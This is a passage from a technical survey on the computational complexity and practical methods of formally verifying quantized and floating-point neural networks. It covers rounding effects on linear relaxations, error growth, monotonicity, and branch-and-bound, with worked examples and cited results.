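The difficulty comes from rounding the weight, not from dividing by three. If the network used the exact weight ⅓ and rounded down only the product, the automaton could check 3y ≤ x ≤ 3y + 2 for integer words x and y with very small carries.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent e and a fraction m, and has the value ±1.m·2^e. Before adding two numbers with different exponents, hardware shifts the digits of the smaller one to the right until they line up with those of the larger. With four fraction bits, for example, adding 1.0110 (1.375) to 1.0000·2^3 (8) requires shifting 1.0110 by three places. The exact sum is 1.0010110·2^3, or 9.375, which rounds to 1.0011·2^3, or 9.5.

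An automaton that reads the two fractions position by position must store one bit for each position of the shift. When the fraction width is written in binary, the shift can be exponentially long, and the state becomes too large. Alsmann and colleagues therefore prove membership in PSPACE only for a constant exponent width E. The exponents then differ by at most 2^E − 1, which limits the shift. The paper notes that this restriction matches real hardware. The formats bf16 and fp32 differ in fraction length but both use 8 exponent bits, so 255 stored bits per number are enough.

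Their proof stores only the last E bits and allows the leading digit to move by at most E places after an addition. Both limits are too low and should be 2^E − 1. For example, in fp32, where E is 8, computing (1 + 2^(−23)) − 1 moves the leading digit by 23 places. The correct limit is still a constant, so using it does not change the result. The proof also reuses the multiplication step from the fixed-point case, including its gap for weights such as ⅓.

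The proof of PSPACE-hardness in the previous section relies on shifting bits by one place. This lower bound needs a separate argument for floating-point numbers, because halving such a number changes only its exponent and leaves the fraction bits where they are. Adding 2 does move them. If x is 1.0110, then x + 2 is 11.0110, which the format stores as 1.1011·2^1, so the fraction shifts one place to the right, from 0110 to 1011, with a 1 filled in on the left.

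For floating-point numbers with unrestricted exponents, Alsmann and colleagues show only that the problem is in NEXPTIME (their Proposition 14). They use the same guess-and-check argument as Henzinger and colleagues and leave open whether the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard.

There is some reason to expect that it is. Adding 2^d to a number between 1 and 2 moves its fraction bits by d places, and the exponent field can represent an exponentially large d in a few bits. In fixed-point networks, shifts over such distances make verification NEXPTIME-hard. A proof would have to show that a short specification can fix the distance d and that rounding preserves the bits that matter.

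Alsmann and colleagues summarize their results as follows, where the last three rows assume that the format is part of the input and its widths are binary numerals:

| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| exact | NP-complete | not considered |
| network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| floating-point, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
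| floating-point, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

For fixed-point networks, the proofs support the NP and PSPACE upper bounds only if the weights have short, exact binary representations. The NP upper bounds for floating-point numbers are less certain because they rest on the claim that a short solution of a linear program also works after rounding. The previous section refuted this claim for fixed-point numbers, and its repair uses integer programs, which do not carry over directly to floating-point rounding.

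Alsmann and colleagues suggest that their automata could also lead to practical solvers. Wolper and Boigelot offer some support for this, having found that the usual worst-case bounds are far too high for automata built from linear constraints. But they did not study neural networks, and nobody has yet published a solver based on the succinct automata.

### Graph neural networks

Verifying a quantized network can be PSPACE-hard even with three-bit numbers if its input is a graph. A graph neural network assigns a list of numbers to each vertex. In every layer, it adds up the lists of a vertex's neighbours and feeds the sum and the vertex's own list into a small feedforward network. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of a graph neural network for detecting bots on a social network. One property to verify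 is that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, regardless of who the account's friends are.

The specifications in this problem are linear and the word width is given in unary, so verifying a feedforward network under the same conditions would be in NP. The additional hardness comes from the size of the counterexample, which is a whole graph. With 20 layers, the output at a vertex can depend on vertices 20 steps away. If each vertex leads to two new ones, that makes about two million vertices.

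Sälzer and colleagues prove hardness with modal logic, which describes a vertex through its neighbours, as in "at least two neighbours have a neighbour with property p". If s neighbours have property p, a neuron can test whether s is at least k by computing max(0, min(1, s − k + 1)). Each further step to a neighbour takes another layer. Such formulas can encode quantified Boolean formulas. They require two neighbours for each universal variable, one for each value, but only one neighbour for each existential variable. The resulting tree records the right existential values for every combination of universal values. The proof by Henzinger and colleagues stores these choices in the bits of very long words rather than across the vertices of a graph.

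All the numbers in this construction are between −2 and 3, so they fit into three bits. Sums stop at 3, even if a vertex has a hundred neighbours with property p. This is enough to decide whether at least one, two or three neighbours have the property.

For the upper bound, Sälzer and colleagues search the tree depth-first. Their algorithm guesses the values at a vertex and its neighbours, checks that they are consistent, and then explores the neighbours one at a time. It keeps only one branch in memory, which has 21 vertices in the example with 20 layers. If the number of layers is fixed and each vertex has at most d neighbours, with d written in unary, the problem becomes easier. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is then in NP, because the counterexample is small enough to serve as a certificate. With three layers and d = 4, for example, it needs at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 vertices.

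Many graph networks also have a global readout, which in each layer gives every vertex the sum over all vertices of the graph. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, prove that this raises the complexity of deciding whether the network accepts some graph that satisfies a given formula. The problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete, again with the width in unary, and is therefore provably outside NP.

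The hardness proof uses a tiling problem on a grid of 2^n by 2^n squares with opposite edges joined. Each vertex that stands for a square stores its coordinates as 2n bits and has links to the squares above it and to its right. Without a readout, a network cannot distinguish whether going right and then up leads to the same vertex as going up and then right, or to a different one with the same coordinates. With a readout, it can count the vertices that stand for squares. If all coordinates occur and there are at most 2^n·2^n such vertices, no coordinates occur twice, so both routes end at the same vertex. The count needs numbers of at least 2n bits. For n = 10, a width of about 20 bits describes a grid of more than a million squares.

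The upper bound relies on grouping vertices by type, where two vertices have the same type if every part of the formula has the same value at both. There are at most exponentially many types. Chernobrovkin and colleagues translate the question into an exponentially long formula about how many vertices of each type exist, and show that satisfiability of such formulas is in NP. They have to assume that the network adds values in a fixed order, because the order can change the result when sums are capped. If the cap is 3, then (3 + 1) − 1 is 2, but 3 + (1 − 1) is 3.

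If the problem also sets a limit on the number of vertices, written in unary, it becomes NP-complete, because the whole graph is then short enough to serve as a certificate.

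## How rounding breaks the convexity behind linear relaxations

Most practical verifiers use a linear relaxation of the network rather than automata. The relaxation is a set of linear inequalities that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly others. A linear program then finds the lowest and highest outputs that the inequalities allow. If all outputs in this range satisfy the property, it holds for the network. If some outputs violate it, the violation may be real or may come from the extra behaviours.

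Linear inequalities always describe a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A linear relaxation therefore includes every point between two valid ones, even if the network cannot reach it.

### The triangle relaxation over exact arithmetic

Consider an exact-arithmetic neuron z = ReLU(s) whose sum s lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron can be active or inactive, and verifiers call it unstable. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with these three corners. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes it by three inequalities:

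z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is tallest at s = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −lu/(u − l). If s lies between −2 and 6, for example, this gap is 12/8 = 1.5.

The gap vanishes once the neuron's phase is known. If l is at least 0, then z = s, and if u is at most 0, then z = 0. Both are linear, so verifiers such as the one in *Fast and Complete* (2020) don't relax these neurons. An exact-arithmetic verifier can therefore remove any gap by splitting the range at 0 and handling each half separately. For the same reason, fixing the activation pattern left only a linear program in the proof that verification is in NP.

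Many verifiers use simpler shapes than the triangle. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes how some replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single bound z ≥ αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, enclose the graph between two parallel lines. The vertical distance between these lines is −lu/(u − l), the same as the triangle's largest gap.

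### The staircase of a rounded neuron

The graph of a neuron that rounds is a staircase, even where the neuron is always active. For example, ⌊x/2⌋ is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The midpoint of these two points is (1, ½), but ⌊1/2⌋ is 0, so the graph is not convex.

The ReLU breaks convexity in a different way. Its graph contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and their midpoint (0, 1) is wrong although both of its coordinates are integers. With rounding alone, an integer midpoint is always right. The reason is that the inequalities from the first section,

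2^k·z ≤ s ≤ 2^k·z + 2^k − 1,

hold at the midpoint whenever they hold at both ends, and their integer solutions are exactly the rounded values. The only wrong points between two valid ones are therefore points with fractions, which a linear program cannot exclude.

Over the real numbers, the two inequalities describe a band around the staircase:

s/2^k − (1 − 2^(−k)) ≤ z ≤ s/2^k.

The band's vertical width is 1 − 2^(−k), which is ¾ for a two-bit shift and 255/256 for an eight-bit shift. No other slope gives a narrower band if the range includes a full step and the sum just before it. For example, suppose k = 2, the sums run from 3 to 7, and the band has slope α. From 3 to 4, z rises by 1 and the band rises by α, so the band must be at least 1 − α wide. From 4 to 7, z stays the same and the band rises by 3α, so the band must also be at least 3α wide. For any α, at least one of these bounds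 is ¾ or more.

Debbas and colleagues prove a similar bound for real-valued sums. Each jump in their staircase rises by 1 at a single point, so every band that crosses a jump is at least 1 wide. Their relaxation is exact only if all sums in the range round to the same value.

An 8-bit neuron has 256 possible outputs, so its staircase can have 256 steps. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of steps grows exponentially with the word width, which makes techniques based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Knowing that a neuron is active removes the bend at 0 but leaves all the steps.

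For example, suppose two neurons both return ⌊s/4⌋ for the same positive sum s, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other and multiplies the difference by 8. The true result is always 0, but the relaxation lets each neuron's value vary independently within a band of width ¾, so it allows any result from −6 to 6. Without rounding, the relaxation would also give 0.

### Error growth over layers

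To see how rounding errors build up, compare a quantized network with an exact-arithmetic network that has the same weights, biases, shifts and clamps but doesn't round. Let the error of a layer be the largest difference between corresponding neurons in the two networks. In the next layer, three things happen to it:

1. The weighted sums differ by at most ‖W‖∞ times the error, where ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix W.
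2. Dividing by 2^k reduces this difference by the same factor, and dropping the remainder adds less than 1.
3. The clamp never moves two numbers further apart.

Together, this gives

next error ≤ 2^(−k)·‖W‖∞·error + 1.

The factor r = 2^(−k)·‖W‖∞ determines how the bound grows with the number of layers. If the inputs are the same, the bound after L layers is 1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−1), which stays below 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1 and grows exponentially in L if r is greater than 1.

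For example, take layers of two neurons with a shift of k = 2 and a bias of 3. If all weights are 1, then ‖W‖∞ is 2 and r is ½, so the matrix contracts errors. If all weights are 4, then ‖W‖∞ is 8 and r is 2, so it expands them. On the inputs 0 and 0, both quantized networks return 0 in every layer, because ⌊3/4⌋ is 0. The exact-arithmetic networks return positive values, which are therefore equal to the errors:

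| Layer | Bound, weights 1 | Actual error, weights 1 | Bound, weights 4 | Actual error, weights 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.3125 | 7 | 5.25 |

If we replace 1 with the exact maximum loss of ¾, the formula gives the actual errors exactly, so no better bound exists in terms of ‖W‖∞ alone. After ten layers, the bound is below 2 for the contracting network, but it reaches 1,023 for the expanding one if the words are wide enough.

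Trained networks can easily have expanding layers. If a neuron has 64 inputs and its weights, as real numbers, have an average absolute value of 0.1, its factor is 6.4, which gives error bounds of 1, 7.4 and about 48 over three layers. The actual errors are usually smaller because errors with opposite signs partly cancel.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) analyses rounding errors in much the same way, but the errors occur in the verifier's own fixed-point calculations, and the analysis assumes that no value overflows.

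Salman and colleagues note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that in linear relaxations, loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. Rounding adds looseness at every neuron whose range of possible values crosses a rounding step, including neurons that an exact-arithmetic verifier would not have to relax.

Debbas and colleagues measured the combined effect on ten ACAS Xu networks, which are small aircraft collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They quantized each network to 6, 8 and 10 bits and bounded the difference between its original and quantized outputs. The bounds were 2.3 wide on average when each input could vary by 3/256, and 1,108 wide when it could vary by 26/256. These widths fell to 1.4 and 706 when they added inequalities that keep each rounded neuron within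 its possible outputs and tighten the relaxation of the ReLUs in the original network.

Rounding cannot cause most of the width for the larger input regions, because at 19/256 the bounds from both methods changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths. The method bounds the two networks separately and then subtracts, so the width includes the output range of each network. The symbolic mode of QEBVerif, a competing tool, gave wider bounds for the smallest region (8.5) but narrower ones for the largest (435).

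### The clamp's upper limit

A clamp has two bends, one at 0 like the ReLU and one at its upper limit C = 2^N − 1. Suppose a 4-bit neuron has a value y between −5 and 20 before the clamp, and leave out rounding for the moment. The graph is flat up to (0, 0), rises to (15, 15) and is flat again up to (20, 15). The smallest convex set around it is a parallelogram:

0 ≤ z ≤ 15 and ¾·y ≤ z ≤ ¾·(y + 5).

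Between y = 0 and y = 15, the relaxation has a constant height of 3.75. The ReLU triangle on the same range is 4 high at y = 0 and shrinks to a height of 0 at y = 20. The upper bend therefore makes the relaxation loose in a region where a ReLU's relaxation becomes tight.

If the neuron also rounds to the nearest integer, the formulas of Debbas and colleagues give a band about 4.23 high. Rounding adds only about 0.5 here, but it increases the height from 0 to 1 for a neuron that stays between the two bends, where the relaxation is exact under exact arithmetic.

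*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds the clamp from two ReLUs, m = ReLU(y) and z = C − ReLU(C − m). Existing methods for ReLU networks can then be reused, but relaxing the two ReLUs separately loses precision. In the example, the triangle relaxations allow a height of up to 4.69 instead of 3.75. Debbas and colleagues avoid a similar loss by treating rounding and clamping as a single operation.

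The upper limit also helps by keeping the error to at most C at any depth, since both networks' values lie between 0 and C. With 4-bit words, the bound for the expanding network reaches 15 after four layers and stays there instead of rising to 31 and 63. A bound of 15 on a 4-bit value is useless by itself, but it keeps the sums in the next layer within a fixed range.

The clamp can remove an error completely. If the exact value before the clamp is 24 and the quantized one differs by at most 7, both are above 15, so both neurons output 15. A ReLU removes errors completely only for negative values.

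### Hardness without any ReLU

Rounding alone is enough to make verification NP-hard. For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1, a neuron that only adds and shifts can compute logical AND and OR:

| a, b | AND: ⌊(a + b)/2⌋ | OR: ⌊(a + b + 1)/2⌋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula 1 − a computes NOT. A network of such neurons can therefore evaluate any Boolean circuit without a ReLU or clamp, using one neuron per gate and some more to carry values to later layers. Deciding whether the network can output 1 when each input is 0 or 1 is the same as deciding whether the circuit is satisfiable, which is NP-complete. Each sum before the shift lies between 0 and 3, so the problem is NP-hard even for very short words.

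The truth table is enough to prove that the gates are correct. The formulas assume rounding down, but other conventions need only small changes. For example, if halves round to the nearest even number, the AND formula still works, and OR can be built from AND and NOT.

Without rounding, the same network is easy to verify. Its linear layers combine into one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so reachability with linear specifications is a single linear program. Alsmann and colleagues remark that discretization often causes hardness in this way, and they cite the same contrast between linear programs over real numbers and programs with integer variables.

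The difference between the two networks can be as large as possible. The formula

(x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

is unsatisfiable, so the quantized network for it always outputs 0. In exact arithmetic, the four clauses have the values (x + y + 1)/2, (x − y + 2)/2, (y − x + 2)/2 and (3 − x − y)/2. They add up to 4 for all x and y. The AND gates just take their average, so the exact-arithmetic network always outputs 1.

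The relaxation is still too loose with bands around the rounded neurons. At x = y = ½, the band for each OR gate allows every value from ½ to 1. If all four clauses take the value 1, the bands for the AND gates also allow 1. The relaxation therefore cannot rule out an output of 1, although the network never produces it. An activation pattern would not help either, because no neuron here has a phase to fix.

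### Addition and multiplication in floating point

Floating-point rounding has a similar effect. Between 2^52 and 2^53, double-precision numbers are exactly 1 apart, so for x between 0 and 1, the computation (x + 2^52) − 2^52 rounds x to 0 or 1, whereas exact arithmetic would return x unchanged. For bits a and b, applying this computation to (a + b)/2 gives a AND b, because the standard rounding mode rounds the tie at ½ to the even number 0. This gate needs only two neurons without ReLUs. If the network first rounds each input to 0 or 1, the NP-hardness argument carries over to floating-point networks.

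Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. Any floating-point program that always terminates, takes finite inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers can be replaced by a simpler kind of program with exactly the same outputs. The replacement performs only a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications with constants, without branches or loops. The theorem covers nearly all practical formats, including 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit. It does not extend to infinite inputs, because adding to infinity or multiplying it never gives a finite number.

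In the proof, Hwang and colleagues use rounding errors to construct networks that map all numbers up to some threshold to one value and all larger numbers to another. By combining such thresholds, they can recognize any set of inputs and assign it the desired output. In exact arithmetic, this would be impossible without a nonlinear activation.

The theorem does not limit the size of the program, so it does not imply NP-hardness by itself. To recognize a set of inputs, the construction adds one term for every box inside the set, and there can be exponentially many boxes. The AND gate above is far less general, but it takes only two neurons, so it is small enough to use in a polynomial-time reduction.

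Rounding does not make every network hard to bound. Interval analysis, one of the simplest relaxations, tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. It still computes the exact lowest and highest output on every box of inputs for the networks that Hwang and colleagues construct. However, training is not guaranteed to produce such a network.

### Loose bands or integer variables

A verifier for exact-arithmetic networks can account for rounding by widening its relaxations. If the network rounds down, only one side of the triangle has to change. Let y be the sum after division by 2^k but before rounding, with bounds l and u. The upper side remains valid because rounding down never increases a value, and z ≥ 0 still holds. The lower side z ≥ y becomes z ≥ y − (1 − 2^(−k)). Any property that holds for the widened relaxation also holds for the quantized network.

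Huang and colleagues added bounds of this kind to Marabou, a verifier originally built for networks without rounding. Their networks round to the nearest integer, so the bounds allow each rounded value to differ from the unrounded one by up to ½. Even when these bounds are too loose to prove the property, they can show that some neurons are always active or always inactive, which simplifies an exact search.

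Tighter relaxations of single neurons may not improve much on this. Debbas and colleagues tried adding inequalities that describe the smallest convex set around each neuron's staircase. This narrowed the bounds on the ACAS Xu networks by less than 0.6% and took considerably longer. Even the best relaxation of a single neuron leaves out how that neuron's rounding error depends on the errors of other neurons, as in the example of two identical neurons.

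A verifier can describe rounding exactly by requiring z to be an integer, but this turns the linear program into a much harder integer program. The number of variables depends on the encoding. Huang and colleagues describe rounding with two inequalities and use 0-1 variables to record which side of each bend applies. Their encoding needs the same number of variables per neuron at any word width. *QVIP* (2022), an earlier tool by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses one 0-1 variable for each possible output value, or 64 per neuron for 6-bit outputs and 256 for 8-bit outputs.

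Integer programming solvers usually begin by dropping the requirement that variables be integers, which leaves a linear relaxation. The tightness of this relaxation therefore affects the running time even of exact methods. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, give the tightest possible formulation for a single neuron with a staircase activation, taking all its inputs into account. This formulation can require exponentially many inequalities, such as 2^n for a ReLU neuron with n nonzero weights, where the ReLU counts as a staircase with two pieces. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette therefore start with a few inequalities and add others only when the current solution violates them. For a neuron with n inputs and k steps, finding a violated inequality takes time roughly proportional to n·log n + k.

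The formulation allows both the lower and the higher value exactly at a jump, because a mixed-integer program cannot describe a graph with missing endpoints. A verifier for quantized networks can avoid this ambiguity by moving each jump to a point between two integers. For example, if the jump of ⌊s/4⌋ at s = 4 is moved to s = 3.5, every integer sum s still gets the correct output.

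## How rounding breaks monotonicity and weakens branch-and-bound

A monotonic function never changes direction, so its highest and lowest values on an interval lie at the ends. Verifiers rely on this to avoid checking every point in between. Each rounding step in a quantized network is monotonic, but a network that is monotonic in exact arithmetic may no longer be monotonic after rounding. Robustness also does not always improve with more bits.

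### Interval bounds stay sound

Rounding down and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so a verifier can bound a neuron's output by computing its lowest and highest sums and then shifting and clamping only those two. The neuron from the first section has weights 5 and −3, bias 2 and a shift by two bits. If its first input is 6 or 7 and its second is 2 or 3, the sum is lowest at 6 and 3 (23) and highest at 7 and 2 (31), so the output lies between 5 and 7 and reaches both values.

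*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) passes such intervals through every layer and allows any monotonic activation function. Interval bounds become loose in later layers because they treat the neurons of a layer as independent, but this loosening also happens in exact arithmetic.

### Sums of rounded terms

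A network loses its direction when it subtracts one rounded term from another. Suppose two neurons compute ⌊5x/8⌋ and ⌊x/2⌋, and the output is their difference. In exact arithmetic, the output is x/8, which always rises with x. With rounding, it can fall:

| x | ⌊5x/8⌋ | ⌊x/2⌋ | Difference | Exact difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
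| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For x between 4 and 6, the rounded output is 0 at both ends but 1 in the middle. A verifier that checks only the ends would wrongly report that the output is always 0. In exact arithmetic, checking x = 6 is enough to find the highest output.

The reversal is local, since increasing x by 8 increases the rounded output by exactly 1. It also requires a negative weight. If all weights are non-negative, the quantized network combines only non-decreasing functions, so its lowest and highest outputs occur at its lowest and highest inputs.

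### Robustness at different numbers of bits

Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a small network whose robustness does not change steadily with precision. Its central part is a chain of three neurons, which compute x/2, then 1 minus that result, then 3/2 times that. One fractional bit is enough to represent all weights exactly, so only the rounding in each layer differs between precisions. For x = 3/2, with rounding towards zero, the chain gives:

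| Fractional bits | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Consider the property that the output exceeds 1/4 for every x between 1 and 3/2. The output never rises as x grows, so x = 3/2 is the worst case. The property holds with one bit, fails with two and holds again with three. With one bit, rounding lowers the first neuron's value by 1/4, and the minus sign in the second neuron turns this loss into a gain that outweighs the rounding loss in the last neuron. With two bits, only the last neuron rounds, so nothing offsets its loss.

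Giacobbe and colleagues also measured how often robustness carries over from an exact-arithmetic digit classifier to its quantized versions. The classifier had 890 neurons, and its quantized versions used between 6 and 10 bits. For 244 test images, they obtained a definite answer for every version:

| Bits | Robust only in exact arithmetic | Robust only when quantized | Quantized accuracy | Robust when quantized |
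|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

Much of the 25% at 6 bits reflects lost accuracy. The 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6% of the images without any attack, and judging by the figures, these images count as not robust. The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is a single image. The total share of robust images never falls as bits are added, but individual images can change in either direction, and some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10.

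Even when both networks are vulnerable, the same attack may not work on both. At 10 bits, a fifth of the attacks computed for the exact-arithmetic network failed on the quantized one.

Adding a bit changes the remainders that neurons drop, and usually the rounded weights as well, so a proof at one precision may not hold at another. To transfer the proof, a verifier also needs a bound e on how much each output can differ between the two networks. If the correct label's output exceeds every other label's by more than 2e at one precision, it is also the highest at the other.

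### Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network

When a relaxation is too loose to prove a property, most complete verifiers use branch-and-bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the usual form for ReLU networks. The verifier splits the input set, or splits on whether an unstable neuron is active or inactive, and then bounds the output in each case. The search ends when the bounds prove the property in every case or when one case yields a counterexample.

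For example, let x lie between 0 and 255, and consider the exact-arithmetic network

a = ReLU((x − 2)/4), b = ReLU((x − 6)/4), z = 8a − 8b.

The property is z ≤ 8. It holds, because z is 0 up to x = 2, rises to 8 at x = 6 and stays there. With the triangle relaxation, however, a linear program finds only z ≤ 11.9, so the verifier splits on the phase of b:

- If b is inactive, then x ≤ 6 and b = 0. The sum for a now lies between −0.5 and 1, and the new triangle gives a ≤ x/6. At x = 6, this means z ≤ 8.
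- If b is active, then x ≥ 6 and a is active too. The network is now linear, with z = 2(x − 2) − 2(x − 6) = 8.

The proof needs only two cases. The first works only because the verifier updates the triangle for a after splitting on b. With the old triangle, the bound at x = 6 would still be 11.9. *Closing the Loop* points out that fast bounding methods can miss such effects because they bound each neuron independently. β-CROWN solves this by adding the split constraints to the bound calculation with adjustable multipliers.

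In general, a branch-and-bound search on a network with n ReLU neurons ends after at most 2^n cases, because fixing which neurons are active reduces the problem to a linear program.

### The same network with rounding

Now let x be an integer, and let both neurons round down after dividing by 4. The output is 0 for x ≤ 5 and 8 for x ≥ 6, so the property z ≤ 8 still holds.

Splitting on the phase of b settles the inactive case, where both neurons return 0. In the active case, x can be any integer from 6 to 255. No phases remain to split, but both neurons' outputs are still step functions. Each rounded value can lie up to ¾ below the unrounded one, so the relaxation allows a − b to reach 1.75 and z to reach 14.

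The verifier can split the range of x, or equivalently the range of a. Splitting at the middle leaves a bound of 14 in both halves. Even for x from 9 to 13, the tightest relaxation of each neuron still gives 14. The interval bounds are exact only when a case fits within one rounding step. For x from 6 to 9, for example, they give a = 1 and b = 0, and therefore z = 8. The active case contains 63 such steps, so a search using interval bounds needs at least 64 final cases, compared with two in exact arithmetic.

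For curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) splits a neuron's input range at selected points and quickly estimates the new bounds to choose which neuron to split. No split makes a curve exactly linear, but halving a short range reduces the gap in its relaxation to about a quarter. For a staircase, the gap stays almost the same until the range is close to one step. The estimate would therefore be little help in the example, because most splits leave the bound at 14.

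When a neuron has many inputs, its possible sums may fit within one rounding step only if nearly all the inputs are fixed. Suppose a neuron reads 784 pixels with weights of absolute value 10 and shifts the sum by seven bits, so each step covers 128 consecutive sums. Each pixel that can change by one brightness level in either direction widens the range of sums by 20. At most six pixels can then vary within a single step, so the search has to fix the other 778.

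### Worst-case numbers of cases

With rounding, a search over neuron values may have to consider all 2^N outputs of each N-bit neuron, or 2^(N·n) combinations for n neurons. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives a larger count of up to 2^((N+2)·n) for an exact integer program. Its encoding needs N Boolean variables per neuron for the steps and two more for the pieces of the clamp, whereas a plain ReLU needs only one. The lower count is enough because it already includes the outputs 0 and 2^N − 1, which correspond to the flat parts of the clamp.

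Fixing every neuron's value may not finish the search, because the inputs must also be integers. For example, a neuron that computes 2x without a shift cannot output 3, but a linear program allows it at x = 1.5. The verifier then has to split again, into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2.

Branch-and-bound can instead split only on the input variables until each case contains a single input vector. With d input variables of B bits each, this takes at most 2^(B·d) cases, regardless of the number of neurons.

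| Network | Splits on | Final cases at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact, ReLU | phases | 2^n | 10^30 for 100 neurons |
| exact, clamp | three pieces per neuron | 3^n | 10^48 for 100 neurons |
| quantized | neuron values, then inputs if necessary | 2^(N·n) value combinations before input splits | 10^241 for 100 neurons of 8 bits |
| quantized | inputs | 2^(B·d) | 10^12 for five inputs of 8 bits |

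These are upper limits, and bounds often settle large groups of cases at once. The quantized network can also have fewer cases than the exact one. For example, an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so it has up to 2^300 phase combinations. If each input can take only seven values, there are 16,807 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Trying every input is impossible for images with hundreds of pixels.

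### Gradients of a rounded function

A complete verifier also tries to find counterexamples directly, usually by following the gradient of the output towards a violation. As Huang and colleagues point out, the derivative of a rounding function is 0 everywhere except at its jumps, where it does not exist. A small change in the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient gives the search no direction.

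Their solution keeps the rounded values when running the network but treats the derivative of rounding as 1 when computing gradients. The gradient depends on the values in earlier layers, so removing the rounding altogether, though simpler, would add an error in every layer.

The substitute gradient follows the slope of the unrounded function, so it can point the wrong way. In the first table, the slope at x = 5 is 1/8, which suggests that a larger x gives a larger output, but moving to x = 6 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

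Giacobbe and colleagues tested another gradient method, designed for quantized networks, on the same 244 images. It missed attacks on three images at 6 bits, four at 7, two each at 8 and 9, and none at 10 bits or on the floating-point network. At 7 bits, it missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images. Gradient search therefore remains useful at low precision, but its failure to find an attack is weaker evidence of robustness there than at higher precision.

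### Completeness of integer branching

Rounding does not make branch-and-bound incomplete. Lechner and colleagues prove that a simple search over input intervals always ends with the correct answer. It works as follows:

1. Pass an interval of inputs through the network and check whether the output bounds prove robustness.
2. If they do not, search the interval for an attack by gradient descent.
3. If this finds none, split the interval along its widest input and repeat both steps for each half.

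The search terminates because the number of inputs is finite and interval bounds are exact for a single input.

As printed, the procedure mishandles ties. If two outputs are equal, the classifier chooses the label with the smaller index, but the robustness test requires the correct output to be strictly larger. A single input with a tie that the classifier resolves correctly therefore fails the test, although it is not an attack and cannot be split further. Accepting such ties solves the problem.

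Over exact arithmetic, the same search can run forever. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0. On an interval from l to u with 0 ≤ l < u, interval bounds allow outputs up to u − l. Splitting the interval shrinks this bound but never brings it to 0, so the search never proves that the output is at most 0.

Integer programs are also complete, and their solvers can sometimes avoid the long enumeration. In the rounded network above, a − b is an integer, so the solver can round a bound of 1.75 down to 1, which proves z ≤ 8 at once. This works well because both output weights are multiples of 8. If the weights have no common factor, rounding the bound on z down improves it by less than 1.

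Huang and colleagues combine an integer program with bounds and gradient search. They tested the combination on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using 100 images and a limit of five minutes per image. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel:

| Radius | Timeouts, integer program alone | With bounds | With bounds and gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
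| 8 | 99 | 62 | 55 |
| 12 | 99 | 99 | 77 |
| 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |

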